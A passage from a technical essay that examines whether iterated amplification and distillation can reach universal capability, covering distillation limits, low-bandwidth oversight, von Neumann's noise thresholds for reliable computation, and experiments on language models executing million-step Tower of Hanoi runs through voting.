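For repeated amplification to work, the new model in each round must do in roughly one consultation's time what the amplified system did in a hundred, and it must lose less capability than amplification gained. It must also learn this from a number of examples that the designers can feasibly collect. Yudkowsky doubted that it could. He argued that an exact imitator needs all the abilities of the thing it imitates as well as its own, which is why a person can't imitate a pocket calculator without pencil and paper. He also estimated that weeding out unfaithful predictors would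 take 14 million samples, each a day of one person's thinking, or about 38,000 years in total. Christiano's best guess was that a constant number of samples per bad predictor would be enough. He also wasn't aiming for exact imitation, and would accept models that "mess up all over the place" as long as their mistakes didn't make them harmful.

Distillation also has a limit that no amount of data removes, because some slow computations have no fast equivalent. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. The rule fits in a table of eight lines, but Neary and Woods report that predicting the row after t steps is among the hardest problems in P to speed up with parallel processing. If a widely held conjecture is true, no machine with a polynomial number of processors can skip most of the steps for every starting row.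 A transformer that answers immediately is a shallow parallel circuit, so under the same conjecture it can't learn to predict the row for every start either. It can if it writes out intermediate steps, but then it works through the slow computation step by step, and distillation saves little time.

Distillation therefore helps only where the slow work has a shortcut. Go seems to be such a case, since a network can learn to produce much of what a search would find without running the search. Stepping blindly through a Turing machine's computation has no shortcut in general. The proofs in the section on building a universal computer rely on this kind of stepping, so distillation is least able to speed up the constructions that make an amplified system universal.

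This is less damaging to Christiano's approach than it may sound, because competing systems can't skip the steps of Rule 110 either. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, reads Christiano as promising only an agent about as capable as some known unaligned learning algorithm. If a task has no shortcut, every system is slow at it. The approach has difficulty when a rival finds a shortcut by direct training and the amplified system has no way to teach that shortcut. We can't infer from the hierarchy theorem how common these cases are.

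### How much one consultation may read

Christiano's safety measures also require much more communication. In what Saunders calls high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between 15 minutes and a day and may read as much of the input as time allows. In low-bandwidth oversight, the person may read only inputs from a fixed, finite set and must pass anything else to other copies unread. This restriction is meant to keep out messages that could corrupt their reader.

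Saunders reports Christiano's guess that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs (about 27 bits) would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits) would probably be unsafe. The smaller set is enough for any two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, about five lower-case letters, or six pixels in 16 shades of grey. The larger set is enough for about seven words, 20 letters or 24 pixels. So the person in a low-bandwidth consultation may be unable to read the question "Which is more soluble in water, table salt or table sugar?" all at once.

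With so few possible inputs, designers could replace the person with a table of 100 million answers. If each answer took a minute to write, a thousand people could complete the table in about ten months of ordinary working hours. Saunders suggests using the table as a test, since anyone who doubts that an amplified lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth consultations could do it.

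A tree without pointers can't be universal. If the original question and every answer must come from the same 10⁸ inputs, the tree can receive only 10⁸ different questions, and a finite table could replace it. In the cell-by-cell construction, for example, a 27-bit question has about 13 bits for the cell and 13 for the time, so the simulation can't get past step 8,191. Low-bandwidth consultations can be universal only if some outside memory holds the material and the person can pass on pointers to it without reading them.

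Even with pointers, large inputs require many consultations. A picture with a million pixels in 16 shades contains four million bits, so looking at each pixel once takes almost 150,000 consultations. If each further consultation reads two reports, combining the results takes about as many again, and each report can be at most 13 bits long, or roughly one word.

Christiano believed that such a system could still recognise a cat. He tried a game in which two debaters argued about a picture in front of a judge. One debater might say that the picture shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then that two lines at the edge of the left ear meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge could check. After three rounds, he concluded that an honest debater can win quite easily, and that amplification could follow the same tree of claims upwards from the pixels. Three informal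 rounds are weak evidence, and going up the tree can take more computation than going down it. The debaters follow one branch, and can get from a million pixels to one in about 20 halvings. An amplified system has no opponent to point out the branch that matters, so it may have to examine a large part of the picture.

Saunders became more nervous about the whole approach. He thought people often judge its prospects by imagining high-bandwidth consultations and then also count Christiano's confidence in its favour, although Christiano is confident in the low-bandwidth version. In that version, Saunders wrote, people first have to figure out how to reason explicitly, and the AI then learns from the result.

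### Workers who run out of time

A person with a week can read far more than 27 bits, but reading leaves less time for work. A worker who lives for L hours and spends r of them catching up has L − r left for new work, so progress stops when r reaches L. The commenter who compared week-long scientists with one long-lived scientist likened the system to generations of alchemists. Each generation condenses what it knows for its successors, but no alchemist can think a thought that takes longer than a lifetime.

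The total work that a chain of workers can accumulate depends on how r grows. Suppose that a newcomer with good notes can absorb 100 hours of earlier work in one hour, and that each worker has a 40-hour week. The first worker contributes 40 hours. The second spends 24 minutes reading and contributes 39.6 hours, and the contributions keep shrinking. The total can never exceed 100 × L, because a newcomer would then spend the whole lifetime reading.

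| Lifetime of each worker | Most work the chain can ever accumulate |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | about 17 hours |
| 8 hours | 800 hours |
| 40 hours | 4,000 hours |

In the last row, 69 workers are enough to match one scientist's year of work (2,000 hours), but a million workers could not match three years. In the first row, no number of workers can match one scientist's week. The commenter had suspected the same of ten-minute scientists.

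The ratio of 100 to 1 is invented, though, and the result depends heavily on the rule for r. If each doubling of the project added only one hour of reading, the 40-hour workers could continue until they had accumulated 2⁴⁰ hours, which is more than 100 million years. If each worker had to read only the part of the project that their own task depends on, r might never grow. Under any of these rules, better notes and a better division of the work raise the ceiling, but adding workers doesn't.

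### State too wide to hand over

Another commenter doubted that interesting problems can be divided this way. Someone searching for a solution keeps in mind where they are, where they have been, and what they thought of the options along the way. The commenter called this "wide" state and expected it to be hard to compress in creative science and engineering. As a contrasting example, the commenter gave the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under linear constraints. Its whole state is one table of numbers, the tableau, so one agent can carry out a step and hand the table to the next.

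The commenter also worried about searches in which one branch uses information from another. In a plain tree search, agents only need to send messages up and down the tree. But a Go program might improve its intuition during a game by using what it learns in one branch to evaluate another, which seems to require links between branches.

Christiano answered that the system can spread its state over many agents, but said it was an open question whether this works. A branch of the tree that needs another branch's result can run that whole branch again, which may be very wasteful. If each of ten branches needs the results of all the ones before it and nothing is stored, the tenth branch takes 512 runs, and all ten together take 1,023. The same kind of repetition turned 20 steps of a Turing machine into about 3.5 billion questions. Christiano again replies that a distilled model would replace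 the repeated branches, but that model would have to predict what a search in this particular game is about to discover.

The simplex example supports Christiano more than the commenter seems to have intended. A tableau can have a million entries, far too many for any worker to read, but in a typical step each new entry depends on only four of the old ones. A million workers with short slips could therefore update the whole table without any of them seeing all of it. State is hard to divide among workers when a single step depends on most of it at once. A scientist's judgment that one approach is more promising than another may be such a step. If so, each use of that judgment would take at least as many consultations as it takes to read everything the judgment draws on, and the workers would still need a rule for combining what they had read.

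## Errors in the components

The argument's first premise requires a component that carries out each step reliably. Most of the constructions so far have assumed this, and a single mistake can make a universal machine's output wrong. Suppose the first clerk who adds one to 1011 writes the 0 correctly but replies "halt" instead of "move left". The tape then ends as 1010 (ten) instead of 1100 (twelve).

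If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a run of s steps succeeds with probability pˢ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to calculate the run length at which the chance of success falls to one half, which is ln 0.5 / ln p. This is 69 steps for a component that is right 99% of the time, 693 steps at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%. To have an even chance of finishing a million steps, the component could make only about one mistake in 1.4 million steps.

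Some procedures recover from mistakes by themselves. To find the square root of 2, a clerk can start with a guess x and keep replacing it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1.5, the next guesses are 1.4167 and 1.4142. If the clerk writes 1.9 instead of 1.4167, the following guesses are 1.476 and 1.416, so the mistake adds only a few steps. A universal machine has to run every program, including those in which one wrong symbol changes everything afterwards, so its designers need a more general way to stop errors from accumulating.

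### How a stored bit fades

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail. The work began as a series of lectures and appeared in print in 1956. One of his examples is a part that stores a single bit by feeding its output back into its own input. In each cycle it fails with probability ε, which flips the bit. If the bit is correct at the start, the probability that it is correct after s cycles is

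½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ.

If each cycle has a 1% chance of flipping a stored bit, the chance that the bit is correct falls to 57% after 100 cycles and 50.1% after 300, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Von Neumann stressed that the main danger is irrelevant output, more than incorrect output. A memory that was always wrong would be as useful as a perfect one, since its reader could reverse every bit.

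Gács (1986) makes the same point about computation in general. Information stored anywhere during a computation decays, so the system must actively maintain it, and reliable computation with unreliable parts has to use massive parallelism. In the office, several clerks would have to carry out the same step, and someone who may also make mistakes would have to compare their replies.

### Three copies and a vote

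Von Neumann's basic remedy is to run three copies of a machine and pass their outputs to a majority gate, which outputs the value that at least two copies give. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability x, independently of the others. The probability that exactly two are wrong is 3x²(1−x), and the probability that all three are wrong is x³, so the majority is wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³.

The majority gate also fails with probability ε, in which case it outputs the opposite value. Its output is therefore wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails:

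x′ = (1−ε)(3x² − 2x³) + ε(1 − (3x² − 2x³)) = ε + (1−2ε)(3x² − 2x³).

The result can go into another vote with two independent signals that have the same error rate, and so on. The table shows what happens to signals that start out wrong 20% of the time.

| Layers of voting | Signal error, ε = 0.05 | Signal error, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.144 | 0.262 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.302 |
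| 3 | 0.075 | 0.331 |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.372 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.430 |
| Limit | 0.059 | 0.500 |

With the better gates, voting lowers the signal's error rate until it settles near 0.059. The rate can't go below 0.05, because the last gate fails that often whatever its inputs. With the worse gates, each vote adds more errors than it removes, and the error rate drifts towards one half.

To find the dividing line, let d = ½ − x, the signal's advantage over a coin toss. The recursion then becomes

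d′ = (1−2ε)(3d/2 − 2d³).

When d is small, the term with d³ hardly matters. The vote multiplies the advantage by 3/2, and the gate's own noise multiplies it by 1−2ε. The advantage grows only if the product of these two factors is more than 1, which means that ε must be less than 1/6. For any such ε, the error of a signal that starts out better than a coin toss settles at

x = ½(1 − √((1−6ε)/(1−2ε))).

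At or above 1/6, the advantage shrinks at every vote, however good the signal was at first.

This shows only that voting can preserve a signal, but a machine also has to compute. A gate that computes may receive signals that are supposed to differ, so a single wrong input can change its output. Its error can then be as large as ε plus the errors of all three inputs. In his proof that computation is possible, von Neumann triples the machinery and takes votes before each computing gate to restore the signals. This construction works only if ε is below 0.0073, though he noted that the figure had "no absolute significance" and that more voting would raise it.

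This method also requires far too many gates to be practical. The number of gates roughly triples with each step that depends on the one before. For a calculation with 160 such steps, it grows by a factor of 3¹⁶⁰, or about 2 × 10⁷⁶, which von Neumann said was somewhat more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

His other method needs fewer components and replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires. In his main example, a bundle means "yes" if more than 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if fewer than 7% do. The gates that do the computation make the signals in a bundle match slightly less, and restoring gates then make them match more closely again. Since no single gate decides the result, the final error can be as small as the designer likes. In the cases that interested him, N was around 20,000. He considered this impractical for the electronics of his day but not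 unreasonable for a nervous system.

### The exact thresholds

The noise threshold is the error rate of the gates above which no arrangement of them computes reliably. Later mathematicians found its exact value for formulas, which are circuits in which each gate sends its output to only one other gate. According to *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007), Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller were the first to establish it for formulas of three-input gates. That threshold is 1/6, the same error rate at which von Neumann's majority votes stop helping.

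William Evans and Leonard Schulman extended this to gates with any odd number of inputs, k. The threshold is

½ − 2ᵏ⁻² / (k × C),

where C is the number of ways to choose (k−1)/2 things from k−1. This gives 1/6 for three inputs, 0.233 for five and 0.271 for seven. A part that can read more at once can therefore be less accurate and still be enough for universal computation.

Two-input gates are the most common in practice but were harder to analyse, because two votes can tie. Evans and Nicholas Pippenger showed that noisy NAND gates can compute every function if they all fail with the same probability and it is below (3−√7)/4, or about 0.0886. Unger then proved that no other choice of two-input gates does better. If every gate fails with at least this probability, a formula can keep a fixed advantage over guessing only for functions that depend on a limited number of input bits, and making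 the formula larger doesn't raise that limit.

Unger's proof tracks how much one input still affects each wire. He fixes all the other inputs, flips this one and measures the change in the probability that a wire carries a 0. Showing that every noisy gate reduces this change would be enough, but some gates can increase it. For example, an OR gate with 10% noise can turn changes of 0.1 on both of its inputs into a change of 0.128 on its output. Unger therefore multiplies each change by a weight that depends on how often the wire carries a 0, and proves that the weighted change shrinks.

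The threshold is less clear for general circuits, where a gate's output can go to several others. Unger conjectured that it is the same for two-input gates. The best general limit he cited rules out reliable computation with k-input gates above an error rate of ½ − 1/(2√k), which is about 0.146 for two inputs. The results he cited therefore don't settle whether reliable computation is possible at error rates between 0.0886 and 0.146.

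A consultation tree without shared memory has the shape of a formula, since each copy replies only to whoever asked it. The theorems therefore describe something close to amplification, but their numbers apply to parts that handle single bits. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) considers gates that handle q symbols, where q is a prime number. It proves that a construction using three-input majority gates can compute reliably at error rates below (q−1)/(q(q+1)). This bound is 1/6 for two or three symbols and 0.133 for five. Other constructions might tolerate more noise.

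### Giving a language model the algorithm

No one knows a language model's error rate in advance as precisely as these theorems require, but it is easy to test whether a model can follow a procedure someone else has written. Many of the tests use the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of n disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg one disk at a time without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255 and 20 disks take 1,048,575.

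Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and other puzzles to models from early 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Claude solved the five-disk version almost every time. Models began to fail at around eight disks, and with more disks their accuracy fell to almost zero. They then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. This did not improve performance, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same point.

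If the models had failed because they couldn't find the method, being given it should have helped. The result seems to count against the first premise, at least for these models. But the mistakes don't fit a constant error rate per move either. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. If mistakes were equally likely at every move, the number of disks wouldn't affect when the first mistake tends to occur.

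Critics blamed the design of the experiments. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the models had to print every move, at about ten tokens each. The limit of 64,000 tokens left no room for a solution with more than 12 or 13 disks. Some models wrote that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen also noted that the larger versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism.

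The river puzzle has no bearing on the results for Hanoi, and the token limit explains only part of them. The moves for nine disks take about 5,000 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed before that point. He attributes this to the models choosing to stop early. That may explain some runs, but it doesn't explain the illegal moves that Shojaee and colleagues observed.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. Almost all of the programs were correct, though he ran only a few trials. This is good evidence that the models knew the procedure, which is different from being able to carry out thousands of its steps. The difference might not matter in an amplified system that can run programs, because the component could write the program and leave the steps to a computer. However, people most want a component for the steps that nobody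 knows how to program.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a simpler test to separate following a plan from making one. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. Yet even the best model in the experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

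The accuracy of individual steps fell as the runs got longer. This may have been because the model's context was growing, or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The model made more mistakes when the history contained more of them. Very large models handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but a history full of errors still made them less accurate.

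Von Neumann had warned about something similar. His theorems assume that each part fails independently, but he noted that a machine whose signals return to their source may "remember" its mistakes and perpetuate them. One of his examples is a part that fires at every other moment. After one mistake, it stays on the wrong beat until it makes another. He proposed shuffling the wires in each bundle so that a signal wouldn't keep returning to the same part.

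A simpler remedy for language models is to remove the earlier turns from the context. When Sinha and colleagues did this, models that answered without reasoning first were less affected by their mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Amplification already works this way if each consultation is new and contains only what the worker needs. This short memory makes it hard for workers to catch up on a large project, but it also protects them from each other's mistakes.

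The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn and get the right total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 could do 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors are independent and any error spoils the total, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps. That is a large improvement on earlier models, but a million-step run at that rate would still almost never succeed.

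### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) achieved such a run in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* by correcting mistakes at every step. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each call to the model included the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next call.

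For each step, MAKER collects replies until one of them has k more votes than any other. The chance that this picks the right reply is easy to calculate if there are only two possible replies, a right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1−p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right reply ahead by k, and suppose it contains a wrong votes. Its probability is pᵃ⁺ᵏ(1−p)ᵃ. If every vote in the sequence is reversed, the wrong reply wins instead, with probability pᵃ(1−p)ᵃ⁺ᵏ. For every such pair, the right outcome is (p/(1−p))ᵏ times as likely as the wrong one. So the overall probability that the right reply wins is

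1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ).

If a component is right 99% of the time, the odds that a single vote is correct are 99 to 1. Requiring the winning answer to lead by k votes raises the odds to 99ᵏ to 1. The table gives the results for the puzzle's 1,048,575 steps.

| Required lead, k | Chance of error per step | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
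| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |
| 5 | about 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

Requiring a lead of four takes slightly more than four votes per step on average. Raising the required lead by one vote allows a run about 99 times as long, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, although it rises steeply as p approaches one half. GPT-4.1 mini made about one mistake in 1,000 steps, so a lead of three was enough. Meyerson and colleagues completed the whole run without an error.

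In von Neumann's machines, the parts that count the votes are as unreliable as the rest. With a language model, an ordinary program counts the votes and makes practically no mistakes, so his limit of 1/6 doesn't apply. Voting can still work when the model is much less accurate than one of his gates, but such a system isn't built entirely from unreliable parts.

Voting is efficient only if each call covers a small amount of work. If p is the chance of getting one step right, and a call must get all m of its steps right, its chance of giving the right reply falls as pᵐ. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the total cost grows by a factor of about 1/pᵐ⁻¹. With p at 99%, this factor is 2.7 for 100 steps per call and about 23,000 for 1,000. This may explain much of the difference from a preliminary result by Sinha and colleagues, who found that majority voting increased the number of steps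 per turn only slightly. In their test, each vote was on the result of many steps.

Doing every step separately also has a drawback. *LEAD* (2026) studies this approach, which it calls atomic decomposition, on the Tower of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces change places in (n+1)² − 1 moves. At each step, the model receives only the current position and returns one move and the next position. Earlier mistakes don't make new ones more likely, because the model doesn't receive the history of moves. But if a mistake gets through, the model receives a wrong position at the next step, has nothing to check it against, and can only continue from it. *LEAD* treats this lack of recovery as a bottleneck in long reasoning. MAKER avoids the problem only if the votes catch every mistake as it happens.

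The million-step run is strong evidence for the first two premises. A component that would almost certainly fail within a few thousand steps by itself completed a million once the system combined its answers, without needing a larger model. The run provides no evidence about where the program comes from, because the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into single moves. They describe the run as a test of execution and leave open whether models can find such divisions themselves.

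### When voting makes things worse

The voting formula assumes that the votes on a step are independent. Voting reinforces the most common answer, even when it is a mistake that most people share. Suppose a group is asked whether Reno or Los Angeles is farther west. The answer is Reno, even though Los Angeles is near the Pacific and Reno is inland, because the California coast runs so far to the southeast. If 70% of people get this wrong, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right answer from 30% to 7%, and requiring a lead of five lowers it to about 1.4%.

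For this reason, average accuracy isn't enough to judge a component. Suppose component A has a 1% chance of a random error at every step, while component B is always right on 99% of the steps and always wrong on the rest. Testing each component once on a sample of steps wouldn't distinguish them. With a required lead of four votes, A has a 99% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, but B would get about 10,500 steps wrong however many votes the system collected.

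Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and the model got no step wrong both times. That test couldn't rule out rare problems, since a single step that the model always got wrong would have had only about a 1% chance of being in the sample. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than if errors had been independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting.

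To reduce these shared errors, MAKER threw away replies that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Roughly 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. The researchers at first used a program that repaired badly formatted replies, but a formatting mistake often meant that the model's reasoning had already gone wrong. Discarding such replies made the first two votes much less likely to both be wrong.

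A consultation tree is especially vulnerable to shared errors because it consists of copies of one person. If that person misunderstands a concept, every copy does too. Schuurmans's universal machine has the same weakness on a small scale. His model always gave the same reply to the same prompt, so asking again would not have corrected a mistake on any of the 29 prompts.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, adding noise to it or using different models. These changes help if a mistake comes from the wording of the prompt or from a quirk of one model. They are less likely to help with a misconception that several models have learned from the same texts. Someone who doesn't know the right answer can't easily tell these two kinds of mistake apart.

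The assumption that there is only one wrong reply is less of a problem, because it is a worst case. If wrong votes are spread over many replies, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. For example, a reply with a 40% chance per vote will usually beat six others with a 10% chance each. For voting to succeed, the right reply has to be more likely than any single wrong one.

Voting also needs replies that the system can compare. Two correct Hanoi moves match exactly, but two good explanations of a physical theory may not share a single sentence. Meyerson and colleagues propose that a language model could judge whether two replies mean the same thing, but then the counting would depend on a component that makes mistakes, as it did in von Neumann's machines. There may also be several good ways to divide a problem that differ in substance, not just in wording. The votes would then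 be split between them, and a bad but obvious division could get more votes than any of the good ones.

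## Whether the threshold is sharp or graded

Whether a component would suffice with unlimited consultations is a yes-or-no question, while how much it achieves with a fixed number of them is a matter of degree. A component can suffice in principle but need too many consultations to be practical. Much of the disagreement about universality thresholds comes from treating these as the same question.

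### The price of a million correct steps

MAKER, the voting system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, is simple enough to answer both. Let p be the chance that one consultation returns the right reply, and suppose that only one wrong reply is possible. For a 99% chance of getting through all 1,048,575 steps, the vote may go wrong at most about once in 104 million steps. According to the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues, the winning reply then needs a lead of

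k = 18.46 / ln(p/(1−p)),

rounded up, where 18.46 is the natural logarithm of 104 million. Each vote widens the right reply's lead by 2p−1 on average, so a step takes about k/(2p−1) votes. The table applies these formulas to components of different quality. The figures are arithmetic on an idealised model, not measurements.

| Chance that one reply is right | Required lead | Average votes per step | Consultations for the whole run |
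|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.3 million |
| 0.9 | 9 | 11 | 12 million |
| 0.6 | 46 | 230 | 240 million |
| 0.51 | 462 | 23,100 | 24 billion |
| 0.501 | 4,616 | 2.3 million | 2.4 trillion |
| 0.5 | no lead is enough | – | – |

(At 0.99, a lead of four would give a 98.9% chance, just short of the target.)

If each consultation cost a hundredth of a cent, the run would cost about $500 with a component that is right 99% of the time, $2.4 million at 51% and $240 million at 50.1%. When the component's probability of being right, p, is just above one half, each step takes about 2.3/(p−½)² votes, so halving the distance to one half makes the run four times as expensive. At exactly one half, both replies are equally likely to win, however large a lead the rules require. Below one half, voting favours the wrong reply.

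Eligibility is therefore sharp in this model, while the cost of consultations is graded. That cost rises so steeply near the threshold that someone paying it would give up long before reaching the threshold.

When there are several possible wrong answers, the threshold is the point where the right answer becomes more likely than the most common wrong one, so it can differ between questions. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that the threshold is still sharp. As the number of votes grows, the right answer's chance of beating a given wrong answer tends to 1 if the right answer is more likely, 0 if it is less likely and ½ if the two are equally likely.

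This means a tiny improvement can be decisive. Schuurmans's universal machine needs correct replies to 29 prompts. Suppose a model with varying replies gets 28 of them right almost every time and the last one right 49% of the time, always making the same mistake when it fails. No amount of voting will make the machine reliable. If that 49% rises to 51%, enough votes will make the machine reliable for a run of any given length, although the model's average accuracy has risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

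### Critical size

Two founders of computer science thought that some kinds of growth begin only above a critical size. In lectures from the late 1940s, von Neumann asked how a machine could build another at least as complicated as itself. The first machine needs both a plan of the second and the equipment to carry it out, so one might expect each generation to be simpler than the last.

His solution uses the plan twice. A constructor, A, builds whatever a tape describes. A copier, B, duplicates any tape without interpreting it. A controller, C, has A build the new machine and B copy the tape, then puts the copy into the new machine. If the tape describes A, B and C, the product is a complete copy of the original. If the tape also describes another device, D, the product contains D and is more complicated than its parent.

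Von Neumann concluded that there is a minimum level of complication below which machines can build only simpler machines. Above it, they can reproduce themselves or build something more complicated. He admitted that his notion of complication was vague. Hall writes that von Neumann took up self-replication while looking for machines that could improve without end and so cross the "complexity barrier". Crossing von Neumann's threshold makes growth in complexity possible, but useful growth also requires good descriptions of the new machines. Somebody has to put these descriptions on the tape, or random changes have to produce them and selection has to keep them, as in biology.

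Turing made a similar comparison in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), using the atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds were "sub-critical", because an idea presented to them produces less than one idea in reply on average, and that a smallish proportion were "super-critical" and could turn one idea into a whole theory. He thought animals' minds were definitely sub-critical, and asked whether a machine could be made super-critical.

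If each idea leads to r new ones on average, the expected total after n rounds is 1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ.

| New ideas per idea, r | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds | Total without a limit on rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10.5 | 64 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 11.6 | 173 | unlimited |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | about 152,000 | unlimited |

The last column shows a sharp threshold at r = 1. After ten rounds, however, minds just below and just above it have produced nearly the same number of ideas, so an observer who stopped there would have no reason to suspect a threshold.

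*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) finds the same kind of boundary in a mathematical model of step-by-step reasoning. A quantity Λ, which depends on the conditions of the task, determines whether additional steps make the error grow or shrink. If Λ is below 1, the error shrinks exponentially, possibly towards a floor that more steps can't lower. At exactly 1, it shrinks only polynomially. Above 1, more reasoning makes the answer worse. For example, if each step multiplied the error by Λ, 80 steps would reduce it to 45% of its original size at Λ = 0.99 and more than double it at Λ = 1.01. Here too, the boundary is sharp only in the limit, and Λ changes smoothly as it crosses it.

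Turing's comparison is more favourable to amplification than it first appears. A small pile fails to sustain a reaction largely because too many neutrons escape through its surface, and adding more of the same material can fix that. Turing applied the comparison to individual minds, but a group of sub-critical people might become super-critical if ideas that would have gone no further with one person reach another who can use them. The threshold would then depend on how well the components share ideas as well as on how good each one is. But nobody has defined "idea" well enough to measure r, and many of the new ideas could be bad.

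### Small changes that greatly widened a repertoire

The physicist David Deutsch gives historical examples of sharp thresholds in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and calls crossing one a "jump to universality". One example concerns Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English mathematician who designed a calculating machine called the Difference Engine. An operator had to set certain cogs to make it produce a particular table of numbers. Babbage realised that punched cards could set the cogs instead. If the machine could also punch cards for its own later use and choose which card to read next, it could do any calculation that human clerks could. He called the improved design the Analytical Engine.

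The two designs used much the same parts, but only the second was universal. Deutsch thinks that jumps to universality happen only in digital systems, because these jumps depend on error correction. A digital signal that has drifted slightly can be returned to the nearest permitted value, whereas small errors in an analogue signal accumulate. Von Neumann's restoring gates make this correction, but they work only when noise is below a threshold. A sharp change in what a machine can compute may therefore depend on a sharp change in how accurate its parts are.

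These examples also show that universality is relative to a domain. Place-value notation can express every whole number with ten symbols, but it needs something extra to express one half. Similarly, a component could be above the threshold for following written procedures but below the threshold for inventing them. Universality also doesn't guarantee speed. Babbage never completed the Analytical Engine, but even if he had, clerks with good tables might have been faster at many jobs.

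### Where people might lie

Hall believes there is a threshold for learning and argues that people are above it, partly because humans are so different from their nearest relatives. Humans and chimpanzees share almost all their genes and had a common ancestor about five million years ago. Hall put the chimpanzee population at about 100,000, roughly the number of humans born every eight hours. He attributes the difference to technology, and the technology to some "mental watershed" that only our ancestors crossed. He adds that Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours but hardly changed their tools in 100,000 years.

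A large difference in results doesn't require a sharp difference in ability, though. If each generation loses slightly more knowledge than it adds, a population's technology stays about the same, but if each adds slightly more, the gains accumulate over thousands of years. In Turing's model, a change in r from 0.99 to 1.01 is enough. The evidence therefore fits a threshold in what a population can accumulate just as well as a threshold in what a single mind can learn. Hall also warned that some of his information about Neanderthals was out of date.

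He finds the example of the scientific community more convincing. One scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, but science as a whole has no obvious upper limit on what it can learn. Scientists have repeatedly abandoned intuitions that seemed inescapable, such as that the ground stays still. If engineers could build a machine with human-level intelligence, they could build many of them and imitate the whole community. This is close to the argument for amplification, because the members may have limits that the community doesn't. But a few centuries of progress can't prove that progress has no limit. Scientists also have instruments, years of training and the chance to run experiments, all of which consultations that last only minutes may lack.

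Hall gives two main arguments against universality. The first is that animals learn many things but soon reach a ceiling, and humans may have a higher one. Childhood learning happens in fixed phases that end, and no known individual improves without limit. The second concerns inductive bias, the assumptions a learner uses to generalise from limited evidence. Strong assumptions make learning fast but limit what the learner can discover, while weak ones leave too many possibilities to search. On this view, any learner fast enough to be useful must be too specialised to be universal.

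Hall replies that people don't all share the same bias. One person may get stuck in the wrong way of thinking about a problem, but the community can try many ways and keep those that work. His example is continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed against the prevailing view. The reply counts against building a consultation tree from copies of one person, since copies have the same bias. Composition might then make every copy's knowledge available to the others without any of them finding the assumption the problem requires.

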